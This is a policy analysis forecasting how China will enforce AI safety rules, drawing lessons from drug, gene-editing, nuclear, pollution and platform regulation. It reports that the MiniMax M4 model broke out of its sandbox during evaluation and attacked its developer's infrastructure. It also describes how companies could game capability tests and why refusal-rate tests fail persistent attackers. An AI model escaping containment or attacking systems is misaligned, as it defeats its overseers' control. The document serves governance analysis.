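| Visible breach | 2: tests find a bad batch, but forged records can fool inspectors | 1: testers can roughly measure hacking skill, but not whether a model would resist control |
| Gate | 3: no new drug goes on sale without national approval | 1: filing covers public chatbots, but not in-house models or open weights |
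| Central sanction | 1: Beijing approves drugs, but provinces license and punish most factories | 2: the national CAC completes filings and can suspend services, but local offices do much of the work |
| Visible, traceable harm | 2: patients fall ill in clusters, though many hospitals report few deaths | 0: the victim of a cyberattack rarely learns which model helped |
| Fit with economic aims | 2: good review helps sell new drugs, but the state also wants very cheap generics | 1: leaders fear disorder, but want rapid growth and to catch up with the United States |

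Medicines score higher than AI on four of the five conditions. These scores are judgments, and another reader could reasonably change most of them by a point. Adding them up would mean little, because a gate matters more than the other conditions. For banned content, AI would score about as well as medicines, since an official can read a forbidden answer and see whose chatbot gave it.

The last row was the hardest to score because the leadership has included AI accidents in its emergency planning but put off an AI law. A serious accident could quickly change the score.

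### What makes AI easier to police

China had 7,690 licensed drug manufacturers in 2020 and has about nine leading AI developers. If Yasuda is right that scale is the root problem in food safety, regulating frontier AI should be more like regulating aviation than regulating farming. This applies only to the companies that train the strongest models. Thousands of other companies build services on those models, and anyone can modify an open-weight model.

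Computing power is also concentrated. Training a frontier model takes a large number of scarce chips in big data centres. Officials can find these centres and could order their operators to report large training runs. But computing power is becoming a less reliable sign of what a model can do. Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3 performed nearly as well as much larger Western models with far less of it. A company could also train parts of a model separately and merge them, or improve a finished model by letting it work longer on each answer.

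The CAC is better placed than the drug regulator was under Zheng Xiaoyu. It is a Party body, and promoting the AI industry is mainly the job of MIIT and other ministries, so it has less of a conflict between promoting the industry and regulating it. It can also have an online service switched off in an evening. That power is very useful once officials know that a particular company has broken a rule, but it doesn't help them identify which model is dangerous.

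### What makes it harder

When officials recovered or sealed more than half of the bottles of the antibiotic Xinfu in 2006, they presumably prevented a similar share of the possible harm. If they deleted 99% of the copies of an open-weight model, they would prevent almost none of the harm, because anyone could make new copies from the rest at almost no cost. Checks before release therefore matter even more for open-weight models than for drugs.

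AI models also change faster than drugs. An approved drug remains the same molecule, so ten-year-old test results still apply if the factory makes it properly. A developer may replace an AI model within months, and the same model can do more when connected to new tools. The drug regulator took about three years to build a proper review staff, and an AI model could be replaced several times in that period.

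Strategic rivalry puts pressure on AI regulators that drug regulators mostly did not face. Officials had no reason to think that weak vaccines would help China compete with the United States, but some may well think that slow AI releases would hurt it. Economic pressure from abroad seems to have weakened enforcement before. After the United States raised tariffs on Chinese goods in 2018, air pollution rose more in the cities most exposed to the tariffs, perhaps because local officials enforced pollution rules less strictly against struggling factories.

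### The gene-edited babies

Some of the worst AI risks could arise inside the company developing a system, before there is a product to check. Medicine has a similar stage, when doctors try a new treatment on people, and China developed its controls over that stage after a scandal.

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced that he had edited the genes of human embryos to protect them from HIV and that twin girls had been born. Chinese guidelines from 2003 already banned implanting edited embryos but, according to the Library of Congress' *On Gene Edited Babies* (2018), contained no penalties. Rules on fertility treatment allowed a fine of up to 30,000 yuan (about US$4,300) on the hospital, and the Criminal Law had no specific offence.

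Officials in Guangdong province investigated He Jiankui within weeks. *Making sense of it all* quotes their findings that he had evaded supervision since June 2016, used forged ethics papers to recruit eight couples, and had healthy people take blood tests in place of participants with HIV. In December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced him to three years in prison and a fine of 3 million yuan for practising medicine illegally, according to *Human genome editing*. The fine was 100 times the maximum in the fertility rules. The state could punish him harshly under a general law once it wanted to, much as it did with Changsheng.

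The legislature then made it a specific crime to implant a gene-edited human embryo in a person or an animal. Since March 2021, anyone who does so has faced up to three years in prison in serious cases and up to seven in the worst ones. Xue and Shang (2022), in *Governance of Heritable Human Gene Editing World-Wide and Beyond*, point out that the law doesn't define "serious". Still, the rule is fairly easy to apply, because a court only has to decide whether somebody implanted an edited embryo, not whether doing so was safe. AI rules that forbid a specific act, such as publishing a model's weights without registering first, would have the same advantage.

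Rules for other experimental treatments took much longer than the vaccine law, which took less than a year. The health and science authorities circulated two draft regulations in 2019, according to *Are we ready for the revision of the 14-day rule?* The State Council issued the final regulation only in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 May 2026, almost seven and a half years after He's announcement. One reason may be that the public was less alarmed. In Li's survey (2026, *The Criminal Law Regulatory Logic and Future Pathways of Gene Editing Technology*), only 12% of the least educated group had heard of the He case, compared with 44% of the most educated.

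While the regulation was pending, many doctors tested cell and gene therapies in trials that only their own hospitals had to approve. More than 1,000 such trials have enrolled over 30,000 people since 2015, twice as many as the company trials that the national regulator oversaw, according to McCarthy's *Girl’s undisclosed death in gene-editing trial raises red flags*. So China controlled the sale of these therapies strictly but had much weaker controls on testing them on people.

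### A death in Shanghai

One of those trials killed its only patient, a six-year-old girl with a rare genetic disorder. CCTV News' *6岁女童基因编辑后死亡，官方通报处置结果* (2026) gives the full findings of the city's inquiry. The ethics committee at Shanghai's Xinhua Hospital asked the researchers for missing safety data, did not get it, and approved the trial anyway on 2 January 2025. In February the researchers received the results of a safety study in monkeys, which showed warning signs, but did not pass them on in time to the doctor in charge of the trial. The girl received the treatment on 24 March and died a week later.

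Her parents had paid 5.3 million yuan (about US$750,000) towards the research and had given some of the staff about 1.06 million yuan in money and gifts. Within days, the hospital's committee blamed the therapy for her death, but neither the hospital nor the researchers told the public. In September 2025 a district health department fined the hospital about US$3,600. The case became public only in July 2026, when *Science* and Retraction Watch published their investigation, *A couple paid more than $800,000 for a gene-editing therapy* (2026). In November the city announced that two researchers had lost their jobs and that several hospital officials had been demoted or disciplined, but it announced no criminal charges. As in the Changsheng case, officials imposed a token fine in private and much harsher penalties after the news broke.

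Joy Zhang, who studies science governance at the University of Kent, told McCarthy that this case was more worrying than He's because it involved established scientists at a leading university. The most relevant part for AI is that the ethics committee saw that data were missing and still approved its own colleagues' work. Ethics committees at AI developers also judge their own colleagues' work, and the whole company may depend on it.

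### What the new regulation changes

The State Council's *Regulation on the Administration of Clinical Research on and Clinical Translational Application* (2025) adds a central check. Researchers must first show in the laboratory and in animals that a technique is safe and effective. Only top-grade hospitals can run a trial, and the hospital's academic and ethics committees must approve it. The hospital must file the project with the national health authority within five working days. The authority has specialists evaluate filed projects, and it must end any trial with major technical or ethical risks. It must also approve a technique before regular use on patients.

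A hospital that conducts banned research faces a fine of 1 to 10 million yuan, or 10 to 20 times its illegal gains if those are at least 1 million yuan. It also loses the right to run such trials for five years. The people responsible face bans of ten years to life. Hospitals and research sponsors may not charge participants, and informants can receive a reward.

The new rules might not have saved the girl. The Shanghai hospital would have had to file in early January, weeks before the monkey results were ready, and the regulation doesn't require a hospital to wait for the central evaluation before treating people. A good evaluator would have noticed the missing safety data, but only if they had read the file in time. Local health departments also do the inspecting and impose most of the penalties.

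The regulation also serves industry. Sun Yat-sen University's *China's New Biomedical Regulation Changes the Game* describes it as a mix of red lines and green lights, with priority reviews and a 20-working-day deadline for approval decisions. The 20 days don't include the time the specialists take. Like the 2015 drug reform, the rules on research came with something companies wanted, which seems to be a common way for safety rules to get adopted in China.

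China can therefore regulate research as well as sales. A State Council regulation on frontier AI could add central filing and fines to the existing ethics reviews. But violations would be harder to detect than in medicine. The girl's parents knew that she had died and talked to journalists, whereas a dangerous experiment inside an AI company might be known only to employees.

### Nuclear power

China's civil nuclear industry meets the five conditions better than its medicines industry does. A few state-owned companies run almost 60 reactors. Each reactor needs a licence from the National Nuclear Safety Administration, which bases inspectors at the plants. Radiation is easy to measure, and the leadership knows that an accident could stop the whole programme. After the Fukushima disaster in March 2011, the State Council suspended approvals of new plants for about a year and a half while inspectors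 checked the existing ones. China has not had a major reactor accident, and most observers consider its nuclear regulation a success, although the regulator is part of the environment ministry and so is not independent in the Western sense.

Openness is the weaker part of China's nuclear safety record. In June 2021 the public learned from the American press that fuel rods at the Taishan plant in Guangdong were damaged, after a French company involved in the plant had asked the US government for technical help. The regulator said that only about five of more than 60,000 rods were damaged and that the plant was safe. The operator shut the reactor down at the end of July.

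The nuclear case suggests that China can enforce demanding safety rules on a small number of powerful companies without an independent regulator. But China had decades of international nuclear experience to draw on, and AI models, unlike reactors, can be downloaded. The developers of frontier AI are also mostly private rivals, each with a reason to release its next model first.

### Air pollution

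Conditions for enforcing air pollution rules were much worse at first. Officials could not see most breaches, local governments controlled the penalties, and economic growth depended on the polluters. In 2013 the State Council set targets for cutting fine particles (PM2.5) by 2017, including a 25% cut in the region around Beijing. Local governments in Hebei and Shandong responded by under-reporting emissions, disabling monitors and delaying enforcement. In the city of Xi'an, environmental officials blocked the air intakes of monitors with cotton gauze.

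The central government then took control of the national monitoring stations and sent its own inspection teams to the provinces. The monitoring network grew from 74 cities in 2012 to 339 in 2021, according to Development Asia (2022), and PM2.5 fell by about 40% between 2013 and 2020. The United States took more than two decades after 1970 to make a similar cut.

The inspection teams seem to deserve only part of the credit. In 2006 the legal scholar Benjamin van Rooij, who later wrote *The Campaign Enforcement Style*, found that China's political campaigns against pollution brought quick results but could not secure lasting compliance. Later studies with better data mostly agree:

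| Study | What inspections did at first | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| Karplus and Wu (2020), in *Crackdowns in Hierarchies* | Sulphur dioxide at coal power plants fell by 25–27% | It rose again once the inspectors had left |
| Feng, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Campaign-style governance of air pollution in China?* | Air pollution fell in the inspected provinces | The effect lasted mainly for coarse particles and sulphur dioxide |
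| *Does the “Miracle Drug” of Environmental Governance Really Improve Air Quality?* | Particles and carbon monoxide fell | Not measured separately; the authors call the overall effect limited |

The studies disagree most about sulphur dioxide, and the last one found no significant fall. Karplus and Wu provide the strongest evidence on whether firms relapse, because they measured sulphur dioxide at power plants, where a change in a plant's behaviour should show up most clearly. The other two studies looked at city air, which also depends on traffic, weather and other factories.

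Karplus and Wu also found that plants answering to the central government went back to polluting sooner than plants answering to cities. This fits poorly with the third condition, since central control should have made them more obedient. Perhaps local inspectors had little power over large central companies once the visiting team had left. Karplus and Wu found that citizens' complaints during the inspections didn't make the improvements last either.

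If campaigns wear off, something else must explain the large and lasting fall in pollution. China's sulphur dioxide emissions peaked in 2006 at about 38 million tonnes a year and fell to around 12 million by 2019, according to the Rapid Transition Alliance. The central inspections began only in 2016. *Does the “Miracle Drug”* suggests that Beijing's regular assessments of local governments may matter more than the inspections. This is plausible, because a local official can wait for an inspection team to leave but can't escape a monitor that reports to Beijing every hour.

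AI enforcement has no such monitor. The CAC counts the posts it deletes and the products it removes, but these counts measure its own activity rather than how safe the models are. Large numbers can also be politically useful. Karplus and Wu (2019) suggested that crackdowns could strengthen public trust in the central leadership even without a lasting effect on pollution, at least until people noticed.

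### The internet companies

The action against internet platforms from 2020 to 2022 is the closest precedent in one way, because it involved some of the companies that now develop frontier AI. It also showed that regulators would punish very large companies. In November 2020 they halted the share sale of Ant Group, a payments company linked to Alibaba, two days before trading was due to start. The sale would have raised more than US$34 billion. In April 2021 the competition regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan (about US$2.8 billion), or 4% of its 2019 domestic sales, for forcing merchants to sell only on its platform. The DiDi case followed that summer.

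The pressure on the platforms lasted about a year and a half. By April 2022 the economy was weak, and the Politburo promised to finish the campaign and support the platforms' healthy development. Keeping up pressure on AI developers would probably be harder still, because the leadership counts their success as a strategic goal.

Some of the changes outlasted the campaign. Alibaba had to report on its compliance for three years, and in 2024 the regulator announced that the company had stopped the practice. Officials were checking one clearly defined behaviour, which merchants could also see and complain about. They did less well with behaviour hidden in software. In early 2023 security researchers, not regulators, showed that the shopping app Pinduoduo was exploiting weaknesses in Android phones to collect users' data and interfere with rival apps.

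## How are China's AI safety rules likely to be implemented?

Over the next two years, Chinese regulators will probably do quite well at enforcing rules on what chatbots say, but rather badly at enforcing rules on what frontier models can do. They already have a pre-release approval step and a workable test for chatbots' answers, but neither for dangerous abilities.

The forecast runs to December 2028. The large developers are the nine companies in SemiAnalysis's count of model releases. China Economic Review lists them as Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. "Most" means at least five of them. A company complies in substance if it achieves the rule's purpose, so a safety report bought on Taobao doesn't count.

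The first table scores each type of rule on the five conditions from the medical comparison, again from 0 (missing) to 3 (fully met). Open-weight releases and in-house work have separate rows because releases are public, while training runs are easy to keep private.

| Rule | Visible breach | Gate | Central sanction | Traceable harm | Fit with economic aims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content and labels | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
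| Filing before launch | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Minors and dependent users | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Open weights | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| In-house development and training scale | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

China has no binding rule yet for the last three rows, so each forecast needs both the chance that China introduces one and the chance that most large developers then comply in substance. A rule counts as binding here if a company can't lawfully release or train a model without meeting it. This includes a recommended standard that officials insist on during filing.

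| Rule | Binding rule by December 2028 | Compliance if there is one | Both | Fact that would move the estimate most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content and labels | In force | 75–90% | 75–90% | A random sample showing how much AI output carries a label |
| Filing before launch | In force | 85–95% | 85–95% | Proof that a live model differs from the filed one |
| Minors and dependent users | In force | 50–70% | 50–70% | Tests of age checks by people posing as children |
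| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 35–50% | 40–60% | 15–30% | A state laboratory with the right to get models before release |
| Open weights | 35–50% | 50–70% | 20–35% | A safety test in the final export rules |
| In-house development and training scale | 10–20% | 25–40% | Under 10% | A duty to report large training runs |

The scores and percentages are judgements, because no data set exists to calculate them from. A reader who disagrees can change either number and multiply again. The "both" column is rounded to the nearest 5%.

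### Rules for public services

Labels are easy to check, and officials have started to check them properly. In the Sichuan mini-program case, they even checked whether exported files kept the visible label (HexCode, *Key Takeaways from the CAC's Latest Enforcement Cases*, 2026). Xinhua reports that Doubao, Yuanbao, Qwen and Baidu's Ernie Bot stepped up labelling during the 2026 campaign, though this is the CAC's own account of its success.

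Large developers still break the rule at times, which is why the estimate isn't higher. In 2026 the CAC sanctioned two ByteDance products, Jianying and Jimeng AI, over labelling, according to *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026). If the report is right, a company with plenty of lawyers and engineers failed to meet a fairly simple requirement, but its size did not protect it from sanctions.

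Filing gets the highest estimate because the register is public and app stores check it. A competitor would notice within a day if one of the nine launched a chatbot without a filing number. The remaining doubt is about what happens after filing, because developers update their models constantly and a local CAC office would struggle to notice an update that a company did not report.

Protection of minors gets the lowest estimate of the three, although Tencent, ByteDance and Alibaba withdrew their AI characters around the day the companion rules took effect. The companies will probably bring them back in dedicated apps, since AI Safety in China reads the rules as encouraging companion services in principle. Compliance will then depend on age checks, which a child can often get round with a parent's phone. Officials can't read every private chat, so they will rely on complaints from parents.

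### Rules for frontier models

Officials now talk about the worst dangers of AI much more than they did in 2023. Premier Li Qiang warned in June 2026 that humanity could end up "losing control" if governments delay regulation, according to OECD's *Chinese Premier Warns of AI Risks, Urges Global Regulation* (2026). In September, AI Safety in China reported that the CAC had flagged loss of control and the use of AI in biology as risks. These statements make a testing rule more likely, but they do little for compliance because nobody has written a good test for companies to follow. In 2025, the Carnegie Endowment called the science of measuring AI risks relatively immature, in China and everywhere else.

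The government seems undecided about open-weight models. In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source and for keeping AI secure and controllable. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, takes this to mean that China wants both and has yet to decide on the balance. At a Supreme People's Court roundtable in May, the law scholar Chen Bing proposed three tiers: filing for basic models, a security assessment for frontier models, and in principle no open release of technology that bears on national security. Jamestown reports that by late July a commentary account run by state television was explaining this logic to the public.

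If such a rule came, developers would probably not defy it openly, because nobody can secretly publish a frontier model. They would also have helped to shape it. The commerce ministry's spokesperson said officials had listened to the main companies before drafting the October export controls. The compliance estimate is therefore somewhat higher for open weights than for tests, where a company could fail to comply without outsiders seeing it.

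Rules look least likely for companies' in-house work, where they would matter most. In December 2026 MiniMax introduced M4, a model with 2.7 trillion parameters. According to *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026), during evaluation and training M4 chained together software flaws to get out of its sandbox, gain higher privileges on outside machines and attack MiniMax's own infrastructure. This happened before the model's public release, and the public knows about it because MiniMax disclosed it. A company that kept quiet about a similar episode would run little risk of discovery.

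The leadership also shows no wish to limit how fast companies develop AI. When American AI executives called for a slowdown in September 2026, China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering". *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (SCSP, 2026) reports that the summit between Xi and Donald Trump that month ended without either side agreeing to slow development. A requirement to report large training runs is more plausible than a cap on them, since reporting would be a small burden on companies.

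### A test for help with biological weapons

Suppose that in 2027 the State Council orders developers to have every new frontier model tested for its ability to assist with biological weapons before releasing it as an online service or as open weights.

Jamestown reports that the Chinese scholar Huang Li, whose research has funding from a major state programme, wants to bar developers from publishing model weights that could help someone work out how to synthesise parts of a biological or chemical weapon. The export list that 商务部 (the commerce ministry) drafted in October 2026 includes technologies involving disease-causing microbes, so the state already treats this kind of knowledge as sensitive.

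TC260 could add biology questions to the filing standard more quickly than the State Council could issue a regulation, but the added questions would not cover open-weight releases.

The developer would test the model first, as it does in filing. The CAC would then need a second assessment from people who know biology, and Shanghai AI Laboratory is the obvious choice among the state-backed bodies.

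The value of testing would depend heavily on what the laboratory measures. The existing filing test counts refusals, and under TC260's 2024 document a model passes if it refuses 95% of the questions it ought to refuse. That is a sensible standard for insults, but a model that refuses 95% of the time has about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of answering at least once in 20 independent attempts, and a determined attacker can try many more times. A pass mark designed for banned content would therefore let through a model that gives dangerous help to a persistent attacker.

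A better test would remove the model's refusals and measure its underlying knowledge. Testers could compare its answers with those of trained biologists. They could also give beginners harmless laboratory tasks and compare those who use the model with those who have only a search engine. Such a trial would take weeks or months, and companies would object to the delay. Officials would also have to decide how much help is too much, a question no government has settled.

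To hide a model's problems, a company could run the tests several times and report only the best result. It could submit the model with its filters on, or train it to refuse the questions the company expects. It could also file one version and run another. Changsheng deceived the state laboratory in a similar way with its vaccine records.

Officials could catch some cheating on safety tests. If a model's weights are public, they could compare digital fingerprints of the files they tested and the files released online, which takes minutes. With an online service, they can't see which version is running, so they would have to retest it at random after launch. Secret questions that change each time would make it harder for companies to train a model for the test. None of these checks would reveal a bad result that a company had deleted.

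Companies would also have honest ways to pass a safety test. Moonshot has shown that a developer can remove dangerous material from its training data. MiniMax restricted some of M4's capabilities in the public version and plans to offer them separately to a small group of Chinese research institutions. Such options make compliance more likely because a company that failed a test would not have to give up its product.

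A suspension of several months is a more credible punishment than closure, and it might be enough to deter companies from hiding bad test results. A fine would be weak against a company that gives its model away, and it is hard to imagine China closing DeepSeek over a failed biology test while competing with the United States. If honest reporting delays a launch by one month, a company caught hiding a bad result loses six months, and each lost month does the company equal harm, then hiding the result benefits the company only if it thinks its chance of getting caught is below one in six. A laboratory that repeats some of the tests itself could plausibly raise the chance to that level.

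Victims' lawsuits would add little. The Supreme People's Court has said that providers of generative AI software are liable for harm only if they are at fault, according to Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*. A developer whose model had passed an official test would have a good defence. A developer that had concealed results would have a much weaker defence, but the victims would first have to find out which model the attacker used.

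Local officials would want the company in their city to pass, because many cities already reward filings with grants or computing subsidies. Few local offices can have biologists on staff, so they would probably forward the developer's report with a favorable note and press for a quick decision. The central CAC would make the final decision, so the larger worry is the tester's independence. Shanghai's government, for example, supports Shanghai AI Laboratory, which might test models from MiniMax, a Shanghai company. Officials could solve this by sending each model to a laboratory in another city.

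If the problem came to light only after launch, correction would work for online models but not for open weights.

A testing rule would probably get the most careless companies to start testing, but it would rarely expose a company that lied about its test results, at least until a laboratory had the staff to repeat the tests. The estimate for compliance is therefore only 40–60%.

### After a serious incident

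A disaster could change these odds quickly. The 2018 vaccine scandal led to punishment within three months and a new law in less than a year, whereas the drug regulator took three years to build an adequate review staff even after it had the money. AI regulation would probably follow a similar course if the public heard about a serious incident and could trace it to a Chinese company's model.

| What would happen | By when | Chance | Main reason |
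|---|---|---|---|
| Suspended services, arrests or dismissals | 3 months | 85–95% | The state has done this in nearly every comparable scandal |
| A new binding rule from the CAC or the State Council | 12 months | 70–85% | The companion rules went from draft to force in about seven months |
| A national AI law | 18 months | 25–40% | Scholars have drafts ready, but officials have put a law off for years |
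| A testing body with enough staff and power over releases | 24 months | 25–40% | Laboratories exist, but agreed methods don't |

The last row is more optimistic than the drug regulator's history would suggest, because testing nine companies' frontier models takes far fewer people than reviewing a country's medicines.

AI may move too fast for this sequence. The two medical laws of 2019 took effect 16½ months after the vaccine scandal broke. At their average pace since 2021, the nine companies would release about 200 models in that time. Abilities also change within a few months. In the summer of 2026, Hogue-Spears wrote in *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built* that no Chinese laboratory had shipped a model in the class of Anthropic's Mythos 5, which can do serious hacking by itself. By December, MiniMax was reporting that M4 had broken published encryption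 schemes that nobody was known to have broken before. Whether or not M4 belongs in that class, a rule written after an incident in August would have been out of date by the time it took effect.

If China writes AI safety rules only after an incident, how much the delay matters will depend on the incident. If a company's chatbot or agent caused the harm from the company's own servers, officials could stop it immediately and write the rules afterwards, much as they did with vaccines. If an open-weight model caused the harm, officials could punish those responsible and write rules on the same timetable, but people would still be using the model. If nobody could trace the harm to a model, it would not lead to punishment or new rules.

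After an incident with open weights, officials would probably suspend all releases of frontier weights for some months (a 50–65% chance), because they can't yet tell dangerous models from safe ones and can easily check whether developers comply with a halt. The suspension would probably fade as its economic costs grew, like the production ban in Linyi.

### Why the estimates could be too low

Hogue-Spears argues that the filing system already amounts to pre-release approval and that Beijing would need to add very little to control models with dangerous abilities. This is the best reason to expect more than the table indicates. The CAC can already keep a chatbot off the market for months, so a decision to include hacking and biology in its review could take effect within a few weeks.

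The state also has a selfish reason to act, because a model that can break into networks is a national asset as well as a danger, and leaders may not want everyone to have it. In July 2026, the commerce ministry called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on the most advanced models, according to Reuters reporting cited by Jamestown. Officials raised the idea of treating leaks or theft of AI technology as a national security offence. Security agencies may care more about such models than the CAC does, and companies would be very reluctant to defy them.

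Developers are moving in this direction on their own. Ma writes that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot have reportedly announced new restrictions against misuse. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), DeepSeek's new policy requires separate approvals for online service and for weights, and refers to the red lines drawn up by Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Laboratory. A regulator could base a rule largely on these promises. Someone convinced by all this might put the chance of an effective testing rule at 40–50% instead of 15–30%.

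### Why they could be too high

Open release serves China's interests, according to Jamestown. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China has only 5% of America's computing power. Publishing weights lets developers elsewhere improve Chinese models and lets Chinese chipmakers adapt their hardware to those models. It also gives the army, banks and ministries models that no foreign company can switch off. Jamestown finds that security concerns have not yet changed the policy of open release.

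Some people in the industry also doubt that there is much to control. A senior engineer at Z.ai told Jamestown that publishing the largest models changes little, because few people have the computing power to run them on a threatening scale. This argument is reasonable for mass hacking or propaganda but weaker for biological weapons, where an attacker might need only a few dozen good answers and could rent the computing power for an afternoon.

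The record on testing is also poor. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 of the 857 releases it reviewed. 刘, writing about DeepSeek's policy, doubts that companies will keep their own commitments when safety conflicts with business. China's first national standards on AI security, released in 2025, dealt with current harms and left out emerging frontier risks, according to AI Safety in China. The drug regulator's review office stayed tiny for 17 years although it was visibly overloaded. On this view, the chance of a working test for dangerous capabilities by 2028 is less than 10%.

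The main disagreement is about whether the missing tests would take years or only a few months to put in place. The optimists are more convincing on open weights, because the commerce ministry has proposed an export licence and could add a safety test to it, although exporters so far only have to register. The pessimists are much more convincing on in-house development, because nobody in government has proposed a way to look inside a company.

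### Signs to watch

| Sign | Position in December 2026 | What would count as progress |
|---|---|---|
| Staff and budget of a testing body | The CAC publishes neither | Job adverts for biologists and security testers, or a budget for testing frontier models |
| First refusal or recall on safety grounds | The CAC's filing notices list only the services that passed | An official decision to hold back or withdraw a model because of hacking, biology or loss of control |
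| Published test results | Results at or before launch for nine of 857 releases | Results at launch for most new flagship models, including tests without filters |
| Export licences for open weights | Nearly automatic in the draft | A safety test, or a waiting period for the strongest models |
| Disclosure of in-house incidents | Left largely to companies, as with M4 | A duty to report them, and a first penalty for silence |

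The strongest sign that China is enforcing its AI safety rules would be a regulator refusing to let a company release a model, because that requires a test, an official with authority over the release and a willingness to disappoint an important company. A refusal may be hard to see, though. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) could privately ask a developer to wait, and outsiders would notice only a late launch with a vague explanation. Growth in a testing body's staff would be an earlier sign, because the body needs people before it can refuse a release.

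The CAC will report more filings, deleted posts and punished accounts each year, whether or not enforcement of frontier safety improves. Certificates from voluntary tests could be similarly misleading, because a company can decline a test it expects to fail.

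## Where do Western analysts misjudge this capacity?

Some Western analysts expect almost nothing from China's AI rules, and others expect nearly total control. Five readings are common, and each is partly right.

### Empty paper or total control

The view that China's AI rules exist only on paper has a real basis in Chinese law. Sheehan, describing this view in July 2023, attributed it to analysts and policymakers in general, without naming anyone. *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by the law professor Angela Huyue Zhang, offers the best support for it, although Zhang doesn't hold the view herself. She draws on research that finds that ordinary commercial cases in China follow the law, while politically important ones follow the leadership's wishes. If that is right, a rule on frontier AI would be weakest in the cases that matter most, because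 a national champion's flagship model is a political matter.

The DiDi case shows that the premise is sound, because the CAC opened its review before publishing rules that clearly covered the case. But companies still can't ignore a rule unless the Party exempts them. Tencent, ByteDance and Alibaba withdrew their AI characters because of a rule whose maximum fine was trivial for companies of their size.

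Other analysts err in the opposite direction, believing that a one-party state can enforce anything it wants. Hogue-Spears made the most careful version of this case in the summer of 2026, arguing that filing is already close to a release gate for dangerous models. The argument is persuasive about the state's power, since a government that can make every chatbot avoid the subject of Tiananmen can surely make a company hold back a model. It is much weaker about the state's knowledge, because officials don't yet know how to recognise a model that would resist control. The same government also left its drug regulator short of reviewers for years, although it could have ordered more at any time.

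These two beliefs lead to opposite errors, but both treat the Chinese state as a single actor. In one, the state does not intend to keep its own rules, and in the other it gets whatever it intends. The Changsheng case would seem to prove either belief, depending on the year. In 2017 officials in Jilin fined the company two days' profit, and in 2018 it received a penalty of 9.1 billion yuan. Different officials applied most of the pressure each year, and they wanted different things.

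AI policy has the same divisions. Sheehan describes China's ministries as fierce competitors, and he found no sign by 2023 that Xi was managing AI rules personally, as he had with private tutoring and Covid. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) traces how the generative AI rules of 2023 became milder. Scholars held roundtables and published proposed changes, Baidu and other companies lobbied quietly, and the economic planning agency signed the rules second, after the CAC. In China the order of signatures is a rough guide to influence. *China's Approach to AI* (Yu, 2026) calls the system "managed pluralism", where many observers describe it as state-controlled.

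### Do the rules slow Chinese companies down?

Helen Toner and her co-authors took this view in a June 2023 *Foreign Affairs* article, which Zhang cites alongside similar warnings from industry experts. The prediction was reasonable at the time, because the CAC's unworkable April draft was still under consideration and the state had just spent two years punishing its technology companies.

The final rules were much easier to meet. Two weeks after they took effect in August 2023, 11 companies had permission to launch. The CAC registered 64 generative AI services that year and 238 in 2024, and the pace has risen since. The rules may still have done harm that these figures miss, because nobody can count the products that companies gave up on. A review that takes months is a burden for a small company, and Zhang accepts that the rules raised costs. But if the burden were crippling, there should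 be signs of it by now.

Two effects of regulation may matter more than delay. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, a conversation from May 2026, Julian Gewirtz, a former China director at the US National Security Council, points out that Chinese regulators have stopped developers from buying Nvidia chips they want. That probably slows frontier work more than filing does. Sheehan suggests in the same conversation that Chinese labs do little voluntary testing for frontier risks because they already have so many compulsory duties. If so, rules on content have made the models less safe in other ways. This is plausible, but hard to distinguish from the simpler explanation that nobody requires the tests and they cost money.

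### Are the rules only censorship?

Gewirtz came close to saying this when he told ChinaTalk that control of the AI sector has "largely been censorship and a few other things", much as the state once left internet companies alone if they removed forbidden posts.

The "few other things" have grown. The 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms already protected delivery workers from punishing schedules, limited price discrimination and gave users the right to switch off personalised recommendations, and platforms did add the switch. The companion rules of 2026 deal with addiction and the protection of minors. The lawyer Sarah Zhao, in *China's new AI rules*, sees the 2026 measures on ethics, agents and human-like AI as a move from broad principles towards detailed duties based on risk. Officials are also worried about jobs. Sheehan writes in *China is getting worried about AI & jobs* that this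 concern has risen steeply over two years, and that the Party now also worries about public anxiety over the issue.

The view that Chinese AI regulation is only censorship is wrong about the rules but nearly right about the tests. Chinese regulators have moved beyond censorship into consumer protection, but they have hardly started to address dangerous capabilities.

### Will China restrain its developers while it is behind?

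*US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) reports that on 15 September 2026 Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, said America could not have a moratorium on AI without losing its edge to China. *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026) describes the reasoning behind such statements, which is that America can't slow down unless China does, and China won't.

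The record supports this reading more than any of the others. Singer and Sheehan find that Beijing loosens control when it feels behind and tightens it when it feels strong. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, a Washington think tank, told Thompson that Chinese labs see themselves as fast followers and think they can build on American work on alignment and security. Labs that expect others to solve the safety problem have little reason to stop and work on it themselves.

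But people who hold this view usually treat China's position as fixed, and their main recent evidence is weaker than it looks. That evidence is the foreign ministry's dismissal of a September essay in which Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slowdown. The essay also called for tighter chip controls on China and described the Communist Party as the chief authoritarian rival. *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Zhuang with Sheehan, 2026) shows that the official replies dealt overwhelmingly with those passages rather than with the slowdown. Calls for a slowdown from other American executives in June and July had drawn no official attack. Zhuang found scepticism among Chinese technologists and policy experts about Amodei's motives and about whether a slowdown could work, but also found a few influential people who were interested in the idea.

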